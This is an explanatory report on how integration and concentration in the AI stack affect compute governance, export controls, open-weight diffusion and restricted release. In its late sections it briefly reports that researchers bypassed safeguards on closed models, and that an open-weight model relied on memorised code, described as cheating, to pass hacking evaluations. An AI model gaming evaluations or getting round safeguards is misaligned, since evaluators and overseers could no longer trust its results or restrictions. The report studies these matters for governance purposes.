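# Integrated or modular: how the structure of the AI industry affects safety and governance

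## What integrated and modular mean in the AI industry

Artificial intelligence reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Some companies design and make computer chips, some run the data centres that house them, some train models, and some build the products people use. This chain is the *AI stack*, and each step is a *layer*, a market that could exist on its own. Economists use the term *vertical integration* when one company controls several layers through ownership or binding contracts. In a *modular* stack, separate companies supply the layers, and the connections between layers let customers switch suppliers.

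The distinction matters for AI safety and governance because many proposals implicitly assume one arrangement or the other. A rule that holds the developer of a model responsible for its use works differently when the developer also sells the product than when a hundred other companies do. People easily confuse how integrated the industry is with how many rivals compete within each layer. An industry made up of separate companies can still have a monopolist at every layer, while ten companies that each own a whole stack can compete fiercely.

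### One chatbot answer, layer by layer

Suppose a tenant pastes a clause from a lease into Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and asks what the clause means. The text goes to a data centre, where a processor runs a trained model on it, and an answer comes back within seconds.

The processor could be any of four kinds. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, lists Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. If this answer came from an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia designed the chip, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactured it, using circuit-printing machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the chain further back, to electricity and refined minerals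 such as gallium.

The data centre probably belongs to yet another company. Anthropic, for example, gets its computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 has signed deals with the rocket company SpaceX, which owns a large stock of Nvidia GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of reporting in Fortune.

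Anthropic trained the model itself. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, until the model produces good text. Developers often buy some of their training material from other companies. Scale AI, for instance, has labelled training data for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the database in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which was built from more than 13,000 public documents.

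Finally, Anthropic built the app where the tenant typed the question, but the model and the product can come from different companies. IBM, for example, puts OpenAI's models inside the platform that its consulting business uses.

If the tenant had asked Gemini instead, Google could have supplied the chip design, the data centre, the model and the app. But no AI company, including Google, is integrated through every layer of the supply chain. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 leading companies and listed Google's parent, Alphabet, as present in chip design, cloud computing and model development but absent from chip fabrication and from lithography, the printing of circuits.

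A company is *upstream* of another when it supplies an input to it, and *downstream* when it buys an input from it. The terms apply to a particular deal, so two companies can each be upstream of the other. OpenAI rents Google's chips, which puts Google upstream, but it also plans to offer its models through Google's cloud, which would put Google downstream. This is why Cen and colleagues treat the industry as a network with loops, though picturing it as a stack is good enough for most purposes.

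For a stack to be modular, the customer must be able to switch suppliers, not just buy from separate companies. Anthropic can partly replace one chip supplier with another because it has written software that distributes its work across the four kinds of chip. Similarly, companies that buy access to models can use routing programs, which sit between the product and the model and can redirect requests to a different developer. But *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a product stays tied to one model if it depends on that model's particular features or on a version that its maker has specially trained. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, go further and argue that today's AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let anyone isolate a failure and correct it easily, which would mean that much of the industry is outsourced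 but not modular.

### Ownership and its weaker substitutes

The simplest way to integrate is to build the missing layer, as Google did with its TPUs, or to buy it, as the data-platform company Databricks did in 2023 when it acquired the model-training company MosaicML.

Aguirre found, however, that model developers and cloud companies usually form partnerships rather than buy one another, an arrangement he calls "quasi-vertical integration." He tentatively suggests that developers wanted guaranteed computing capacity for large training runs, while the big technology companies wanted capable models without giving up their breadth.

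One such tie is an exclusive supply contract, in which the developer promises to run its models on only one cloud or the cloud company gets the sole right to sell them. Exclusivity can end while much of the relationship continues. The database of Cen and colleagues includes a description of Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology and an April 2026 blog post that calls the partnership "transactional, not exclusive". According to that post, Microsoft keeps access to the technology through 2032, and a news report from the same day puts Microsoft's investment at more than $13 billion. Any claim that Microsoft and OpenAI are or are not integrated should therefore probably include a date.

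Cloud companies also take minority stakes in AI developers. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with $1.25 billion for a minority holding. A stake can tie a developer to its investor more closely than its size suggests when the investor pays in cloud credit. For example, a cloud company might invest $1 billion, of which $800 million is credit that the developer can spend only in the investor's data centres. The developer would get computing capacity without having to raise the cash, and the investor would get shares and a customer that would lose its unspent credit if it left.

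The last substitute is a licensing deal in which a large company pays a start-up for the right to use its models and, at about the same time, hires its founders and many of its engineers. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in 2024. The start-up continues to exist and nobody has bought its shares, but the people who could have built its next model now work for the large company.

### How many layers, and how many rivals

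*Horizontal concentration* is the degree to which a few companies supply a single layer. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

In a hypothetical market, four cloud companies hold shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Squaring the percentages and adding them gives an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. United States agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a more intuitive measure, showing that this market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 companies of equal size.

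If the two smallest companies merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. If the largest cloud company, which has no models of its own, instead buys a model developer, it still has 40 percent of the cloud market, and the developer's share of the model market doesn't change. One company then controls two layers, but the HHI of each market stays the same.

Akimitsu also acknowledges that a high score on the index may mean that efficient companies won customers, and that the score depends on where one draws the boundary. For example, frontier models, those at or near the highest current capability, come from many companies but overwhelmingly from two countries. With those limits, Akimitsu's scores range from moderate for models and cloud to the maximum for ASML's machines.

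Putting the two properties together gives four combinations.

| | Few rivals in each layer | Many rivals in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| **High vertical integration** | One company designs the chips, runs the data centres, trains the model and sells the only assistant (stylised) | Eight companies each run a complete stack and compete for the same users (stylised) |
| **Low vertical integration** | ASML makes the printing machines and TSMC most of the advanced chips, each dominant in its own layer (real) | Many hosting companies run freely available models for many makers of applications (real, for those two layers) |

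The American telephone system was close to the top-left cell for much of the twentieth century, when AT&T made the telephones, owned most of the local lines and carried the long-distance calls.

A call to "break up" a large AI company can mean two different things. Separating its chip, cloud and model businesses makes the industry less integrated (down a row in the table) but creates no new rival to any of them. Dividing the company into two complete competitors makes the industry less concentrated (to the right in the table) and leaves integration unchanged. Writers often describe integration and concentration together because they often occur together, since a company with the money to dominate one layer can also buy its way into the next. For example, Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, locates advanced AI in "a small group of vertically integrated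 technology companies", where "small group" refers to concentration (the columns) and "vertically integrated" to integration (the rows).

A single product can also fall into different cells at different layers. Marciniak observes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so a customer with many models to choose from may have very little choice further upstream.

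### Where the main companies stand in late 2026

Google operates in the most parts of the AI industry. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits its results to a "deep full stack approach", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Its cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and its Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Google is integrated but not closed. It sells TPUs to outside customers, owns part of Anthropic, and supplies computing capacity to both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with its own.

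OpenAI and Anthropic are integrated only downstream. Each trains models, sells access to them and runs its own applications, sometimes competing with the companies that buy access. Both depend heavily on others for computing capacity.

OpenAI is spreading that dependence across several suppliers. It will rent 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips for six years, Dina (2026) reported in November in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. It also plans to buy TPUs from Google, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, which cites one unnamed source and gives no terms. OpenAI has designed its own chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom and intended to deploy it before the end of 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*. The Broadcom plan is for 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is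 Building Its Own AI Chips*, which is more than twenty times the capacity in the AMD deal. OpenAI is now mostly a customer, but it will be considerably more integrated if that plan succeeds.

Anthropic is moving upstream into computing infrastructure through contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News, partners in this programme provide the buildings and power and run the sites day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic aims to rely less on suppliers that are also competitors. Published totals for its commitments differ because, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, one estimate of $807 billion mixes firm commitments with potential spending, while a Reuters figure of at least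 $518 billion comes from an earlier confidential prospectus. Reuters added that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a contract limits a buyer's freedom to change suppliers for years, even though neither side owns the other.

Nvidia is expanding in the opposite direction, from chips towards the user. It publishes its own models, and in September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. It also invests in its customers, although the amounts are unclear. In February 2026 one outlet described a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a figure that Nvidia's chief executive called "never a commitment", and another described a deal of roughly $20 billion.

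Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This separates the model layer from the data-centre layer more completely than any contract could, since a hosting company can serve the model without its developer's involvement. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service for switching between models, so the figure probably overstates the position of open-weight models in the wider market. A company that releases weights can still be integrated in other ways. Xiaomi, for example, also makes phones and can put its models into them.

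### The claims for each structure

Supporters of integration say that it saves on negotiation and gives the customer a service whose parts fit together. Economists add an argument about price that dates back to Spengler in 1950. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and sells 10 − *P* thousand units at a price of *P* dollars. A single company that controls both the chip and the application charges $5, sells 5,000 units and earns $25,000. If one monopolist sells the chip and another the application, the chipmaker charges $5, the application maker adds its own margin and charges $7.50, and they sell only 2,500 units. The two companies together earn $18,750, so customers and companies both do worse. This argument needs a monopolist in each layer, so it applies to the left-hand column of the table. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a trade-off for a company that owns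 its model. The company pays no licence fee and has more reason to adapt the model well, but it gives up the chance to move to a newcomer's model that might be easier to adapt.

Aguirre suggests that integrated companies may be better able to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards, and that regulators may find it harder to learn what inputs those companies use.

Supporters of a modular stack argue that a company that specialises in one thing tends to do it better, and that customers can replace it if it does not. They also argue that separate companies can check one another and that no single company gains control of the whole stack. Critics respond that responsibility for harm is divided among many companies and that a failure at a shared supplier affects everyone downstream. When a model's weights are open, supporters value the freedom to inspect and modify it, while critics object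 that nobody can recall it.

People also often argue for or against integration with claims about the number of rivals, which is a matter of horizontal concentration. Aguirre notes that if there were fewer rivals, they might race less and agree on standards more easily, but power would be more concentrated. These claims apply as much to companies that control one layer as to companies that control five.

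## Where governments and suppliers can block access to computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that *compute*, the processing capacity that trains and runs models, is a particularly effective place for governments to intervene because processors are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, can be copied and sent abroad within minutes.

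Computing power has four properties that make access to it easier to control. It is detectable, because a large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips from a customer. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access to the records can count chips and hours. And the supply of chips is concentrated, so a government has to deal with only a few companies.

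Measuring compute takes little more than multiplication. Suppose a developer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 34 percent of that in practice. Multiplying these figures gives a total of about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations.

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations

Nobody can calculate the quality of an algorithm in a similar way. But Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing very little compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls because controls can also expose trade secrets and give too much power to whoever runs them.

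### Which layers have the fewest suppliers

A control works best where customers have no other supplier. Akimitsu used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to score market concentration in the layers of the AI stack as of July 2026. The last column converts each score into the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
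| Use of frontier models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Chip designers have almost no alternative to TSMC's packaging, whereas a developer that loses its cloud supplier can try several others.

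The order of the layers is more reliable than the exact scores. The scores come from a single author, Akimitsu, and the score for models uses one routing platform, OpenRouter, to represent the whole market. The cloud score uses revenue instead of installed capacity, and the memory and packaging shares are estimates from market trackers. But any errors would have to be very large to reverse the order. If TSMC's share of packaging were 70 percent instead of 90, that share alone would still add 4,900 points to the packaging score.

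Akimitsu adds that the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input, not paying more for it. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose the metal gallium accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would add about 0.1 percent to that cost, but a manufacturer that can't get gallium can't make the chip. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began to require export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, so governments that Washington is trying to restrain can also use chokepoints.

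### From the factory to the cloud customer

The main control on compute today is the American export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need one. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

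Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. It took effect on the 19th.

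Suppose a data-centre company wants to buy 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It operates in a country where exporters can normally ship them without a licence, and it plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company based in China.

The controls start with chip manufacturing. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed, and for the companies that package and test those chips. All of these companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when BIS hasn't approved or authorised the designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

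The exporter then has to find out who will use the chips. It needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in the restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 1,000 chips in the example are over the limit. They would still be over it if they were split between two data centres that share work as a single system, or rented to a company in a third country that trains a model on the Chinese company's behalf.

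The exporter depends on the data centre for this information. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lawyers differ slightly on what happens if the data centre won't answer, but on either reading the exporter can't ship the chips and plead ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) says BIS will presume the exporter knew of a violation, while National Law Review describes the silence as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

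The data centre's operator also has duties after delivery. If it first rents all 2,000 chips to local customers and a Chinese company later starts renting 1,000 of them, the operator needs authorisation for the change, even though no chip has moved.

The limit is far below what a frontier developer needs. At the rate in the earlier calculation, 750 chips would take about 13 years to complete the 90-day training run. The rule therefore covers much smaller jobs than frontier training, including running finished models for customers. It exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports them.

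The courts may not uphold all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access but hasn't become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised companies that thought they were complying.

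### Reporting large training runs

Export licences do not restrict an American company that trains a model in an American data centre. To learn about such training, a government needs developers or cloud companies to report it.

The United States began to build such a system in 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the run in the earlier example. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model on that scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold, but it requires the developer to give notice, not the cloud company.

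| Control | Who has to act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chip exports by destination or by the buyer's headquarters | Exporters | In force. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November |
| Licences for chips in data centres with restricted customers | Exporters and data-centre operators | In force since 19 November. Existing arrangements need a licence within 90 days |
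| Checks on chip designers | Foundries and packaging companies | In force. BIS tightened them in November |
| AI Diffusion Rule (worldwide chip licensing and controls on some model weights) | Exporters | BIS never enforced it and has now rescinded it |
| Reports under Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cloud companies | Ended with the order |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers tell the government, and cut off the ones that break the rules. Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for this, and they can often measure power use and the traffic between chips.

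These measurements can help distinguish training from other work. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers trained a classifier on data from more than 3,000 computing jobs, and it identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of model was running. But researchers in this field had mostly generated the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and no customers were trying to hide anything. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if every mistake might lead to a false report to a regulator.

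A cloud company has to see a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that special hardware would eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else, but when they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial data centres.

### When the cloud company trains its own models

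If a developer tells a regulator that it used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, below a 10²⁶ threshold, but its cloud supplier's bills show 1.2 × 10²⁶, the regulator can question the discrepancy. If Google trains a Gemini model in its own data centres, both numbers come from Google. There is also no separate supplier to cut off computing power, so Google would have to cut off its own project.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a cloud company and a developer that belong to the same firm have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They gave the same warning about close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. A weaker version of the problem probably exists without shared ownership, since a cloud company that reports its largest customer may lose that customer.

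An integrated company can supervise its own work more closely than an outside cloud company could, because its managers can inspect code and data that the cloud company never sees. But the government then has to trust those managers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud companies, and rules that keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers. They also say a company shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by describing its computing as internal use. A public register of chip sales would help too, because the seller's records would show roughly how much compute the company owns.

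### Chips designed in-house

Google's TPUs make it less dependent on Nvidia, but they do little to reduce a government's power to block its access to chips, because Google still relies on an outside foundry and on ASML's machines. According to Akimitsu's figures, TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging and three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, so Google probably has little choice of supplier for those steps either. A government that could stop TSMC from serving a customer could block the customer's supply of chips it designed itself as well as Nvidia's.

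American rules can already keep a chip designer from getting its chips made. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hasn't approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers based in some countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorised, so the rule disrupts their business immediately unless BIS has already approved them individually.

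Governments and suppliers still lose some control when a developer switches to its own chips. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI processors, by an estimate that Akimitsu cites, but it can't cut off a developer that no longer needs its chips, and its sales records no longer show how much compute that developer has. Control moves from the chip designer to the foundry that makes the chips. It would weaken much more if the developer, or a government that supported it, also acquired advanced chip factories.

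Ownership also affects how the export rules apply. American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five added countries, as long as their suppliers report the shipments every month. But WilmerHale finds no exemption for American companies in the rule on data-centre customers. Google could therefore send TPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence for the destination, but it would still need a licence to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

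### How many companies could refuse

Suppliers, like governments, can block access to compute, by refusing to sell if they think AI development has become too dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, Heninger argues that such refusals are most likely to slow AI when each layer of the industry has only one company and no company controls several layers.

Heninger imagines five monopolists, each with one job: making the processors, maintaining the operating systems, collecting the training data, training the base models, or adapting those models for particular uses. Any one of them could slow the others down if it became worried, since the others couldn't switch to a competitor. If a single company did all five jobs, everything would depend on its caution alone. Either arrangement would remove the pressure to race against rivals, but with five companies there are more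 chances for somebody to object. Heninger concedes that none of the five could stop development completely, because there are several ways to make progress.

One reply is that a single company is easier to supervise. A government would have one set of records to inspect and one board to hold responsible, and it wouldn't have to work out which of five suppliers knew about a problem.

The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Each company refuses to continue with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A layer stops only if all its suppliers refuse, and development stops if any layer does. With *k* separately owned layers and *n* suppliers in each, the probability of a stop is

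1 − (1 − 0.3ⁿ)ᵏ

For integrated companies, *k* is 1, because each company makes a single decision for all its layers.

| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **One company runs all five layers** | 0.30 | 0.3³ = 0.027 |
| **Separate companies run each layer** | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 | 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵ = 0.13 |

Separating the layers always raises the probability of a stop, so Heninger's argument holds in both columns. But with these numbers, competition makes a bigger difference than integration. Going from one supplier to three cuts the probability by a factor of six or more, while separating the layers raises it by a factor of three to five.

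The actual industry has some layers with one supplier and others with several. Suppose lithography and packaging each have one supplier and the other three layers have three each. The probability of a stop is then 0.55, and the two monopolies alone would give 0.51. ASML, in lithography, and TSMC, in packaging, would therefore hold almost all the power to refuse.

To match the five separate monopolists, government supervision would have to raise the integrated company's probability of refusing from 0.30 to 0.83. That might be possible if the government could order the company to stop, but it would have to notice the danger first.

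These results depend heavily on the assumption that companies decide independently, but companies would probably all react to the same alarming test result or public disaster. If they made the same decision every time, the probability would be 0.30 in every cell of the table, and neither integration nor competition would affect it.

Refusals can also be mistaken or self-interested. If each company had a 5 percent chance of blocking the others for a bad reason, such as extracting a higher price, the chance of an unjustified stop would be 23 percent with five separate monopolists, compared with 5 percent for the integrated company. A refusal to sell new chips would delay the next generation of models, but developers could keep running current models on the chips they already have.

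Finally, companies differ in what they know about a model's dangers. A developer sees its own test results, but ASML, which sells machines to chip factories, can't directly see what any model can do. So the suppliers whose refusal to sell would have the greatest effect are likely to learn of a danger late, unless a developer or a government tells them.

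## How capability spreads when models can be separated from their developers

Controls on computing power affect who can train a model, but who can use it afterwards depends mainly on how its developer supplies it. The developer can put the model in its own product, such as a chatbot. It can also run the model for other companies, which send requests over the internet through an *application programming interface* (API). Or it can publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

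Suppose a developer learns that its model will help people break into a common make of hospital router. If the model runs only in the developer's own app, the developer can search its logs for people who asked about the router, ban them, and change the model for everyone at once. If the developer offers the model through an API, it can do nearly the same, but may know only which business sent a request, not which person typed it. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

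| | Developer's own product | Developer's API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor use** | Developer | Developer sees the requests, and the application's maker sees its own users | Whoever runs the model |
| **Refuse a customer** | Developer | Developer can refuse a business, which can refuse its own users | A hosting company can refuse its customers, but nobody can refuse people who use their own hardware |
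| **Repair a fault** | Developer | Developer | Developer can offer a new version, but each operator decides whether to install it |
| **Withdraw the model** | Developer | Developer | Nobody |

The biggest change comes when a developer goes from offering a model through an API to releasing its weights, because with an API the developer controls both the model and the servers that answer requests. Some supervision can remain after the weights are released, since many customers pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company can keep logs and block people. But a customer that one host refuses can go to another.

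Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get around those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block these methods once they know about them.

### How far open models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI compared open and closed models for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

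The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated repeats of the scoring. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months. Epoch says both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

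The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier, but only in hacking. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so neither result shows what would happen against a well-protected company.

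AISI warned against generalizing from these results to other capabilities. It also said the results do not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped in April.

Later tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, give conflicting results about the gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on Epoch's hacking index. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model about five months older, on one benchmark of *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to break in. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

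In a third test, the security company A Security placed GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside its own hacking system, where they matched or beat five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security built the target applications for the test, so no model could have memorised them. Memorisation can distort other results. When the evaluation company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code.

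The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported in November that the gap could reach nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. That month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, far above the scores in Epoch's May comparison.

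Open models are often cheaper to run, which gives customers a reason to accept an older level of capability. AISI put the cost of one long attack simulation at about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Capability also moves to smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. When someone runs a model at home, no cloud company can see what they do with it.

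### Copying capability without the weights

Other companies can copy some of a model's capabilities even if its developer keeps the weights secret. In *distillation*, a company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only the access that any customer has.

Tom's Hardware describes distillation as the widely presumed reason for China's rapid progress, though several leading Chinese developers deny it. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

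Because a developer runs the servers, it can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful to a copier than the answer alone. A copier also learns little about how to do tasks that the original model refuses. This may be partly why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the British and American governments tested its ability to write exploits. The Decoder, which reported the test, suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

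Developers can also reach a given level of capability with less training compute than before. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored about 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many, and scored 146. The 750 chips in the export-rule example would need 13 years for a frontier-sized training run but about six months for one the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Distillation may account for some of the reduction in training compute.

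Neither route necessarily lets others catch up with the leaders, since the leaders can use the same efficiencies on much larger training runs. But both make it cheaper to match what the leaders' models could do a year or two ago.

### Giving strong capabilities only to vetted users

In a *restricted release*, a developer gives a model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to users it has checked. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It gave trusted security teams access through Project Glasswing. Those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026).

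OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Suppose a hospital's security team wants access to a model. The developer confirms who they are and lets their account make requests that it blocks for everyone else. It then keeps logs and closes the account if the team starts to attack other people's systems. The developer can do all of this only if every request passes through servers it controls. If a second company had its own copy of the weights, the developer would have to trust that company to make the same checks.

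Restricted release therefore requires one company to control both the model and how it is served, but not the whole stack. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Mythos even though it rents most of its computing capacity from other companies.

Restricting access to a model protects people only until another developer openly publishes a similar one. If no other developer could build one, the first could keep the restriction for as long as it liked. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so defenders probably had more time than they would after an ordinary release.

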